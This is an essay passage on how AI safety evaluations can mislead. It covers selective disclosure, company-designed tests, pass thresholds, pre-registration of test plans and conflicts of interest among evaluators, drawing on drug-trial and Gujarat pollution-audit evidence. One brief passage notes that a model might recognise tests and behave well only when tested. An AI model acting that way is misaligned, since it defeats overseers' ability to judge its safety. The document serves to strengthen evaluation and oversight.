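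In the running example, suppose the company would publish a pass but withhold a failure, and there is an even chance that it ran the test. If it publishes nothing, readers should raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to about 15%. If they knew that the company had run the test, they should raise it to 47%. The first increase is much smaller because readers don't know whether there was a result to report.

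Readers may also be too trusting. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the participants on the other side weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports get little feedback of that kind, since most models don't cause a disaster that would reveal what a company left out.

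Even perfectly sceptical readers need some way to penalise a developer for withholding results. The buyers Grossman describes can refuse to pay. The people at risk from an AI model may not be its customers, and if the developer alone decides whether to release it, these people's suspicion may have no effect.

### Choosing a test that suits the company

Full and honest disclosure doesn't solve the problem if the company chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2009 working paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow published as an article in 2011, describes a hypothetical prosecutor and judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and may design any investigation, but the law requires him to report its full outcome.

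Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty. She isn't naive, and nobody has lied to her, but she is right 70% of the time, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

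A release decision can work the same way. Suppose a regulator permits release only if the chance that a model is unsafe is 5% or less, and that chance is 10% before testing. The test that best serves the company would pass every safe model and about 47% of unsafe ones, which leaves a passing model with exactly a 5% chance of being unsafe. The regulator would then permit release about 95% of the time, compared with 90% if the test were perfect, and nearly half of the unsafe models would reach the public.

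Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can design any investigation and that the judge knows its error rates. No AI company can design a test that precisely, which limits the danger. But a regulator that doesn't know how often unsafe models pass is worse off than the judge, because it can't tell a pass on a lax test from a pass on a strict one. A company that doesn't have to report every result also has more freedom than the prosecutor.

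### Pass marks when the applicant runs the trial

A regulator could respond by making the test harder to pass, and how hard it needs to be depends on what the applicant stands to gain. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a drug company that pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it would not run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

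To deter bluffing, the regulator has to keep the false-approval rate below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval, which is 1% in the billion-dollar case. A later paper, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023), drops the assumption that the company is certain about its drug. It shows that if companies don't lose money on average, the share of bad products among those approved is at most the false-approval rate multiplied by profit and divided by cost. A false-approval rate of 0.25% would therefore limit the share to 25% in the same case.

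The first paper also shows how much selection matters financially. For a drug worth $10 billion and trials costing $50 million in total, a company testing a placebo loses $44 million on average if the regulator requires two successful trials, but gains $444 million if one success out of two is enough. The US drug regulator approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after only one of two trials had a statistically significant result.

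The rule would require very strict tests of AI models. If an evaluation costs $5 million and a release is worth $1 billion, unsafe models should pass less than 0.5% of the time, and the test in the running example passes 20% of them. But the rule works by discouraging bad applicants from applying, and an AI developer has already paid to train the model, so the cost of one more evaluation will hardly deter it. The theory also assumes that the applicant can't influence the trial's outcome, whereas AI developers choose the prompts, tools and tasks. In another respect the rule may be stricter than necessary, because it assumes that a bad product earns as much as a good one. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation also deter bad applicants, and this applies to AI companies to some degree.

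Very strict pass marks keep good products off the market. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing (2025)* therefore looks for the pass mark that minimises a combination of wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections when applicants decide whether to take part.

A regulator can allow repeated testing if every result counts. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study applicants who gather evidence over time and choose when to stop. They show that a bad applicant can't profit on average, whenever it stops, if rewards follow a particular kind of running score. In the running example, such a score starts at 1, and the company multiplies it by 4.5 after each pass and divides it by 8 after each failure. An unsafe model's score stays at 1 on average and has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the company keeps testing. A safe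 model can reach 100 with four passes in a row. If a single pass were enough, an unsafe model would have about a 99% chance of getting one within 20 attempts. The guarantee fails if the company can leave out a failed run.

### Releasing, holding back or testing again

The release decision depends on both the remaining risk and the harm each possible mistake would do. The decision-maker should release the model if the probability that it is unsafe, multiplied by the harm from releasing an unsafe model, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the harm from needless delay. Kaur uses this rule to work out how much evidence a test must supply.

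Suppose releasing an unsafe model would cause $2 billion of damage and holding back a safe one, perhaps for months of extra work, would cost $100 million. The rule then permits release if the risk is below about 4.8%. The risk is low enough after a pass on a single planned test, but not after a pass that was the best of five results. The table compares the expected costs, including those of running one more independent test of the same quality and releasing the model only if it passes.

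| Evidence so far | Risk that the model is unsafe | Release now | Hold back | Test once more, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned pass | 2.4% | $48 million | $98 million | $19 million plus the cost of waiting |
| A pass chosen from five tests | 7% | $139 million | $93 million | $37 million plus the cost of waiting |

Another test is worth waiting for if the delay costs less than about $29 million after the planned pass, or up to $56 million after the selected pass. The hurried outside test described earlier, which clears 80% of unsafe models, would justify a delay costing only about $5 million after the planned pass. A test is not worth any delay if its result would not change the decision.

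A company needs much more evidence of safety when an unsafe release would do more damage. If the release would cost $100 billion, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.1%. Starting from a 10% risk, the company would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 111, which takes four independent passes. For rare harms, collecting enough evidence can become impractical. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from half that rate, this regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful response. To distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from half that rate, the regulator needs 92,097.

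The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage would put the cost of releasing after the selected pass at $14 million instead of $139 million, and would release. Delay also harms the public, because people go without a useful product and a less careful competitor may release one first.

These figures for a further test are correct only if its errors are independent of the first test's, and a change of tester doesn't guarantee that. If a model recognises both tests and behaves well for both, passing the second adds almost no evidence that the model is safe, whoever ran it.

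## Pre-registration: fixing the test before seeing the results

Pre-registration lets a company that ran only one test show that it didn't pick the result from several. The company files a dated plan before testing, and readers can later compare it with the report. The plan also states the pass mark and what the company will do if the model fails, both of which become tempting to change once a launch is at stake.

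AI testers have unusual freedom to adjust their methods. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) showed this with an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine language models, three standing instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers to make 2,430 versions of the experiment. On the usual index, people score between about 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that their estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on the version, a researcher could have published a respectable study finding human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the opposite effect.

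John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that pre-registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because the expense of recruiting people discourages researchers from running an experiment twenty ways, and without that expense they need some other restraint. Safety tests cost far more than a dollar, but once a team has built an automated one, rerunning it with a different prompt is cheap.

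### What goes into the plan

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluation into six phases and puts registration at the end of the third. The evaluators first write down the project's purpose, what they want to measure, and their resources. They then choose and justify their methods and specify how they will analyse the data. In the third phase they draw up a timetable and deposit everything written so far in a time-stamped repository. They collect data only after this, starting with a small pilot, and then analyse it. In the sixth phase they draw conclusions and complete the registration by filing the final report alongside the original plan, explaining every difference between the two.

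The protocol separates an evaluation's purpose from what it measures because, as Carro and her co-authors point out, many evaluators start with what to measure and never state what the result is for. If the purpose is to decide whether to release a model, the plan should say which result would stop the release.

Evaluators may depart from the plan for good reason, such as a broken scoring script or a task that turns out to be impossible. *Evaluation Cards* recommends a log that gives the time of each departure and the reason for it. The log should also state whether the team had already seen any scores, since dropping a broken task before the model attempts it is much less suspicious than dropping it after the model has solved it.

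The framework behind *Evaluation Cards*, which draws on 52 papers about evaluation practice, calls for evaluators to register two plans. The first, registered before they build the test, states the test's scope, the kinds of task and the criteria for leaving tasks out. The second, registered before they run the test, states their hypotheses, thresholds, expected scores and which results they will publish. A company that registers only the second plan could already have discarded every task that its previous model solved, and registering the first plan as well makes that harder to hide.

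A test plan is of little use if every possible result would lead to the same conclusion. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion about a model's risk. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered these criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In their invented example, a company tells British and American government testers beforehand that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. These include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and attackers getting past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.

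Read literally, this criterion only requires a company to disclose whether it pre-registered, so a company that says it didn't can still get full credit. That is reasonable for a reporting standard, but a high STREAM score therefore doesn't show that anyone fixed the plan in advance.

### Who holds the plan, and how readers know its date

Scientists usually file their plans with a public registry. The Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted date-stamp each plan and let researchers keep it private for a while. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical trials, opened in 2000 and now lists more than half a million studies.

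A public plan could reveal tasks that a developer has good reason to keep private. The developer can instead publish the number of tasks, the pass mark and the stopping rule, and deposit the tasks and prompts with a government institute or a review board. Carro and her co-authors allow for private registrations of this kind.

A company can also prove that a plan existed before testing while keeping it secret. It computes a hash of the plan, the same kind of digital fingerprint that can identify a model's weights, and publishes the hash before testing. When it later publishes the plan, anyone can recompute the hash, which won't match the original if the company has changed even one character. The company should add a long random string to the plan before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise guess a short plan by hashing likely versions until one matches.

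A company could still publish twenty hashes for twenty different plans and reveal only the one that worked out. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, discuss the same trick with ordinary registries and note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, while OSF makes every registered plan public after an embargo. A registry of sealed safety plans would need similar rules, so that readers could see how many plans a company had registered and the company couldn't keep the unfavorable ones sealed forever.

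It is harder to prove that testing hadn't already begun. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that they have collected no data, which makes testing early riskier for their reputations but doesn't rule it out. An outside evaluator can give stronger evidence by registering the plan before the developer grants access to the model, since both sides will have a record of when access began. A developer has its own model from the first day of training, so readers have to rely more on its word.

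### Pilots and open-ended probing

Testers need to try out prompts and tools before they commit to a plan, but they could try many versions and register the one that gave the result they wanted. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers report how many prompts they tried, which models they used and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Researchers who tried many prompts may simply have been careful, but readers should know about the ones they didn't register.

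If a team tries fifteen prompts in a dangerous-capability test, keeping the highest-scoring one makes the test harder to pass than keeping the lowest-scoring one. To settle the choice in advance, the plan can require the team to develop its prompts on separate practice tasks and use whichever setup scores best there. Vaccaro also allows plans to include decisions that depend on results. For example, researchers might commit to using harder questions from a reserve set if a pilot model gets more than 90% right.

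Some of the most useful safety testing can't be fully planned in advance, because an expert trying to get past a model's safeguards adapts each message to the last reply and may devise new attacks along the way. Carro and her co-authors accept that their protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory work. But a plan can still set the amount of effort, such as three specialists working 40 hours each, define what counts as a successful attack, and promise a report whatever the testers find. If they find nothing, readers will know how much effort went into the search.

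A test is confirmatory if it checks a claim stated in the plan, and exploratory if the researchers were looking for anything interesting. In most sciences, an exploratory finding remains provisional until a new study confirms it. In safety testing, this caution applies mainly to reassuring results, since a harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence with or without a plan. If an unplanned experiment suggests that the model is harmless under a particular setting, the testers should register a new test, because they may have tried many settings before finding that one. Claims about how often a model misbehaves need the same care whether the reported rate is high or low, because a group that tries ten scenarios and publishes the worst has shown that the behaviour can happen but not that it is common.

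### A sample registration

The following plan is for the earlier example of a hacking test, which a model passes if it solves fewer than 10 of 50 tasks. The numbers are invented, but a real plan could be about this short.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Can the model break into computer systems well enough to need the company's stronger safeguards? |
| **Model version** | The release candidate, in a copy retrained to comply with every request. The company records a hash of both sets of weights. If it trains the candidate further, it repeats the test. |
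| **Tasks** | 50 find-the-flag tasks, which an outside group draws at random from its private pool after the company lodges this plan. |
| **Elicitation budget** | Three weeks of work on prompts and tools, using 20 separate practice tasks. The team keeps the setup that scores highest. In the test, the model gets ten attempts at each task and up to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. |
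| **Scoring** | Automatic. The model solves a task if any of the ten attempts returns the flag. If a server fails, the testers repeat that attempt once. |
| **Validity check** | A reference model known to have the ability must solve at least 15 of the 50 tasks, and the tested model must refuse fewer than 2% of attempts. Otherwise the test is void. |
| **Threshold** | 10 solved tasks. |
| **Stopping rule** | The testers run all 50 tasks. If the model solves 7, 8 or 9, they run one more set of 50, drawn in the same way. They run no other repeats. |
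| **If the model stays below the threshold** | It passes with 6 or fewer solved tasks, or with 7 to 9 followed by fewer than 10 in the second set. The company may release it with ordinary safeguards. |
| **If the model reaches the threshold in either set** | The company holds the release until the stronger safeguards have passed their own registered test. |
| **If the test is void** | The company makes no claim about the ability, repairs the test and lodges a new plan before trying again. |
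| **Reporting** | The company publishes every score, including those from void tests, and a log of departures within 30 days of its decision. |

The stopping rule makes a pass stronger evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 25% chance of solving each task, and a harmless one has a 10% chance. With a single set of 50 tasks, the dangerous model would pass by scoring below 10 about 16% of the time. The plan requires a second set after a near miss, which would reduce that to about 4%. The harmless model would still pass about 97% of the time, so it would be about 23 times as likely to pass as the dangerous one, up from 6 times with a single set.

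Suppose instead that there is no plan, and the company runs a second set only when it dislikes the first result. The dangerous model would pass about 30% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 3. The company might run the same tasks on the same model in both cases, and readers couldn't tell which rule the company had followed from a report that said only "the model solved 8 of 50 tasks".

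The validity check guards against a registered test that is a bad one. If the tools don't work, the reference model will fail as well, so the company can't present a broken test as a pass. If the testers think of a better tool halfway through, they should use it, log the departure and report both scores, since a change that makes the test harder to pass deserves little suspicion.

### What registration revealed about antidepressants

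Medicine has much more experience with registered plans than AI does. Companies that want the FDA, the American drug regulator, to approve a drug must register every trial they intend to use as evidence. The FDA therefore knows about trials that never reach a journal, and in 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used its files to find out what doctors could not learn from journals. Their study covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a later critique of the evidence for these drugs.

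The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. The other 36 had negative or questionable results. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, reports that 22 of these remained unpublished and that 11 of the 14 published papers conveyed a positive outcome. A doctor who read every journal article would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

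These trials all had plans. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which extended the sample to 105 trials, found ten negative trials that were published as positive. Their authors had left out unfavourable outcomes, or had replaced the main outcome named in the plan with a secondary one that came out better. Researchers could not have discovered this from the articles alone, but they could also read the FDA's reviews, which analysed the trials according to their original protocols.

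So registration didn't stop anyone from ignoring a plan. It protected the FDA, which held the plans and judged the drugs by them, much more than doctors, who read only the articles. A plan for an AI safety test would have the same weakness if a company filed it and nobody looked at it again. A named person, preferably outside the company, needs to compare the plan with the report and publish the differences.

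### Before-and-after comparisons

Turner's study shows that registration exposes selective reporting. It is harder to tell whether registration also changes the results that researchers report. The best-known evidence comes from heart disease. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined all 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. A trial counted as large if its direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

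The drop from 57% to 8% is so large that registration may well explain much of it. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, which may have ended researchers' freedom to hunt for a favourable outcome. But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising drugs first. Without a group of similar trials that went unregistered over the same years, nobody can say how much of the drop registration caused.

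In a registered report, a journal reviews the study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers from the same period. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

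Scheel and her co-authors cautiously suggest that reduced bias is plausibly part of the reason. But researchers chose the format themselves, and those who expect a negative result have more reason to seek a promise of publication in advance, so registered reports may attract riskier hypotheses. The format also combines a fixed plan with a guarantee of publication, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Evidence on ordinary pre-registration, where nobody reviews the plan, is more mixed. For AI safety, the guarantee of publication may be the more valuable safeguard, because the easiest way for a developer to deal with a bad result is to leave it out.

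Registration is also less powerful for AI safety tests than for drug trials. A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, so if it registers a small or sloppy trial, it will probably fail to find one and lose its approval. An AI company usually wants its test to find nothing, and it will probably pass if it registers a sloppy one. Fixing the outcome and the analysis in advance is therefore enough to discipline a drug company, but an AI developer's plan also has to guarantee a minimum effort.

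### Registering a test for the next model

A common objection to pre-registration is that AI models change too quickly. By the time a team has written, discussed and lodged a plan, the developer may have replaced the model. Thomas and her co-authors use this turnover as a safeguard against p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They focus on researchers who use language models as instruments, for instance to classify thousands of documents. These researchers can p-hack easily because they can always run the model again.

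In their protocol, researchers settle the whole procedure using existing models, then register it with a precise rule for which future models qualify. They then run the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model that any company releases. They can't have tuned their prompts to that model, because they had no access to it when they registered the procedure.

To test the idea, Thomas and her co-authors chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to classify each of 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had capable language models, so the correct proportion of AI reviews was zero. In the other, the model had to pick the lower-calorie day in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day was lower about half the time. They imagined a dishonest researcher who wanted to show that AI reviews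 were common, or that people ate less on the second day.

The researchers ran both tasks in 11 configurations. Some changed the wording, such as by suggesting that polished prose might be a sign of AI. Others added worked examples, changed how random the model's answers were, or gave the model ten items at once. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

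The researchers began with 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and registered their plan on 25 March 2026. Six more qualifying models came out over the next two months. Across all 20 models, the review task produced 23 cases where a configuration gave the false result and a later model was available for comparison. In 17 of them (74%), the same configuration failed on the next model. In the diary task, this happened in 32 of 44 cases (73%). The margins of error are wide, roughly 54% to 88% for the reviews and 58% to 84% for the diaries.

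The confirmatory test used xAI's Grok 4.20, which came out six days after the registration. Seven configurations had produced a false result on OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the last model before Grok, and six of those seven failed on Grok. The exploratory follow-up used the five later models.

The researchers also disclosed a departure from their plan. GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before the registration, but the plan didn't list it among the earlier models. The researchers added it for completeness and said so in a footnote. They considered the change irrelevant to the confirmatory analysis, but the result of six out of seven depends on it. If they had used the last model on their original list, GPT 5.3 Chat, the published scores would give five out of five. The departure made the result look slightly worse, and readers can check this only because the plan, the footnote and the scores are public.

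A dishonest researcher could try to beat the protocol by registering the configuration that worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of the hacks. When the researchers considered one company's models at a time, it stopped at least half, though some of those groups were very small. The protocol also preserved real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, a run on the next model detected the difference about as reliably as a second run on the same model.

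Waiting for a better model without committing in advance wouldn't have worked as well, because four of the six later models still gave a false result under at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search the configurations would have found it. Committing in advance required a short wait, with a median of about ten days for someone who registered on a random date.

The diary figure is less impressive than it looks, because a configuration could easily count as a hack by luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials. In the diary task, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration counted as hacks. Among configurations that had counted as a hack on one model, the rate on the next model was only slightly higher, at 27%, which suggests that many of these hacks were lucky scores. The protocol is well suited to removing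 luck, but the diary task provides little evidence of how it would handle a strong and deliberate bias.

The protocol would stop a company from searching for prompts that happened to make a particular model look harmless, but not from registering a weak test. This limit matters for safety tests because their most worrying bias is weak elicitation, which lowers the scores of current and future models alike.

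The approach also suits outsiders better than developers, who can experiment with their next model for months before its release. An independent group could register a test on current models and commit to running it on the next release above a stated level of ability, whichever company it came from. The plan would need to be precise enough for a third party to tell whether a new model qualified. Thomas and her co-authors recommend naming the model families, setting measurable conditions such as a price or a minimum benchmark score, and deciding in advance what to do if a new family appears.

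### How often anyone registers a safety test

Nobody seems to have counted how often developers or outside evaluators pre-register safety tests, but the practice looks rare. Carro and her co-authors mention that UK AISI reported using pre-registration in 2024 to speed up its work while maintaining quality. They add that UK AISI and others who recommend pre-registration give few details on how to do it.

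Developers' reports contain few signs of pre-registration. None of the three that Reed and colleagues examined said what result would have changed the company's conclusion, which is the least a plan would have to include. Carro and her co-authors looked at more recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the companies had chosen particular tests, or whether they had run others and left them out. The thresholds in companies' safety policies are a partial plan at best, and companies have sometimes changed them later.

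*Evaluation Cards*, the largest collection of evaluation records, covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results, but it can't show how often evaluations are pre-registered. It leaves plans made before a test to separate registries because such plans usually don't appear in published documents. *Evaluation Cards* also reports that 96.5% of the published combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. In most of those cases, a registered plan would have been hard to check because the reports didn't say what the testers had done.

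Researchers who study evaluations are further along in adopting pre-registration than the companies that conduct them. *Evaluation Cards* pre-registered its literature review, and Thomas and her co-authors registered their experiment.

The usual excuse for not pre-registering is lack of time, and it has some merit. Carro and her co-authors say that their protocol can be counterproductive on a very short schedule, and SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. But much of a safety test stays the same from one model to the next. A developer or an evaluator could register a standing plan once, with the tasks, scoring, threshold and consequences, and apply it to each new model. Before each round of testing, it would then only need to file a short note of any changes. This would take about an hour, so it would fit even into a four-day evaluation.

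## Conflicts of interest among developers and outside evaluators

Even a registered plan leaves some decisions to the people who run the test. In the earlier hacking example, a model passes if it solves fewer than 10 of 50 tasks. Suppose it solves 12, but may have reached three of the flags through bugs in the tasks rather than by breaking in. If the tester discards those three, the count drops to 9 and the model passes. Otherwise it fails. Either choice is defensible, but a tester who stands to gain from a pass will probably find the case for discarding more convincing. A conflict of interest can therefore change a result without anyone being dishonest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

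### How an interest can bend a result

The conflict is clearest inside the company. AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, so a tester whose findings delay a launch may reduce her own wealth. She also depends on the company for promotion and works alongside the people who built the model. She may check failed tests for bugs more carefully than passed ones, so errors that favor the company are more likely to remain. Her shares also give her a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but a delay costs money now, while a disaster may never happen or may mainly hurt other people. The company could pay its safety testers in cash instead, but their total pay would have to be as high as that of other staff, or good researchers would choose other jobs.

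Outside evaluators can have similar ties. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that evaluators may hire from AI companies, whose former employees usually can't sell their shares for some time. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer also has a reason to seem easy to deal with. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

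A developer that selects its own evaluator can influence the result before testing starts. Evaluators differ in what they look for and how readily they call something dangerous, so a developer can choose a lenient one and then not interfere with its work. This resembles publishing only the best of several test results, but it is harder to detect because the stricter evaluators never ran a test, so there is no unpublished result to find.

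Paying evaluators is most dangerous when payment depends on their findings. A flat fee is safer, though a developer can still decline to fund the extra time needed to investigate a suspicious result. An evaluator's other business with the same client can create a stronger conflict of interest than the fee. Koivula and Tlaie note that Arthur Andersen was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, when it overlooked signs of fraud.

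Even an evaluator paid a flat fee has a reason to please the developer if it hopes to be hired again. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

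Access to AI models can create a conflict of interest just as money can. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs developers to provide early models, and a company that resents a harsh report can retaliate quietly, for example by offering four days of testing next time instead of ten. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this pressure. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among auditors' main difficulties.

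Evaluators also depend on what a company's staff are willing to tell them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees and said they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

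Shared staff and friendships are harder to regulate. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of twelve research organisations behind AEF-1, and found people with ties to several organisations in the field. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. These ties are not improper, but a tester is more likely to accept an innocent explanation of an odd result from a former colleague than from a stranger, and two evaluators who learned the work together may overlook the same problem. The field is so young that banning such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

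The evaluators also wrote their own conflict rules. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR. OpenAI has since chosen Transluce as one of its embedded assessors.

Evaluators can have an interest in finding alarming results. Many evaluation groups exist because their founders and donors think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Bak-Coleman traces much of the field's growth to money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in these risks. An evaluator that never found anything worrying might struggle to raise funds. A developer can try to reproduce an alarming output, but this doesn't test whether the evaluator chose the right things to study. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that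 affect people most. A group funded to look for catastrophes could neglect those harms even when acting in good faith.

An evaluator may have reasons both to please the developer and to alarm its own donors. These incentives don't reliably cancel out, and readers can't tell which is stronger.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change their results comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

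The system had formal safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples, which suggests that auditors often didn't take all of them.

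Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The other 240 plants stayed in the old system, where they reported paying an average of 24,000. In the new system, technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

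In the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible and attract little attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, and the pollution levels they reported were 50% to 70% higher. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

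Nine audit firms worked in both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports in one system with its own reports in the other. The same firm was more truthful when the plant no longer chose and paid it and someone might check its work. This is a good reason not to trust an evaluation just because the evaluator seems honest.

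The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so the experiment can't show which part produced the results. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. Repeat measurements would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

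### Drug trials that manufacturers sponsor

The false readings in Gujarat were fairly crude, but there is evidence of a subtler bias in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would find the same. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about harmful side effects, too few to show whether the two groups of studies differed.

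Study quality, as usually measured, didn't explain the gap. The manufacturers' studies were about as good as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). A manufacturer can run a careful trial but choose a question that favours its drug, for instance by comparing it with a weak alternative. The manufacturers' conclusions also matched their own results less often, which is a reason to look at the scores in a system card before reading its summary.

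Some of the gap may be real, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random and manufacturers may pay for trials of their most promising products. The figure also comes from drugs and devices, so it gives only a rough sense of scale for AI. In the running example, a pass on a single planned test leaves a 2.4% risk that the model is unsafe. If sponsorship made an unsafe model 27% more likely to pass and didn't affect safe ones, that risk would be about 3%, well below the 7% when a company reports the best of five tests. A conflict of interest does more damage when it leads to selective reporting, or when nobody checks the work, as in Gujarat's old system.

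### With only a few qualified evaluators

Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the Gujarat experiment each year, and they offered more capacity than the new system needed. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. Perhaps three groups could test a new model's biology skills in depth. If one has just hired staff from the developer and another is busy, there is only one left to choose.

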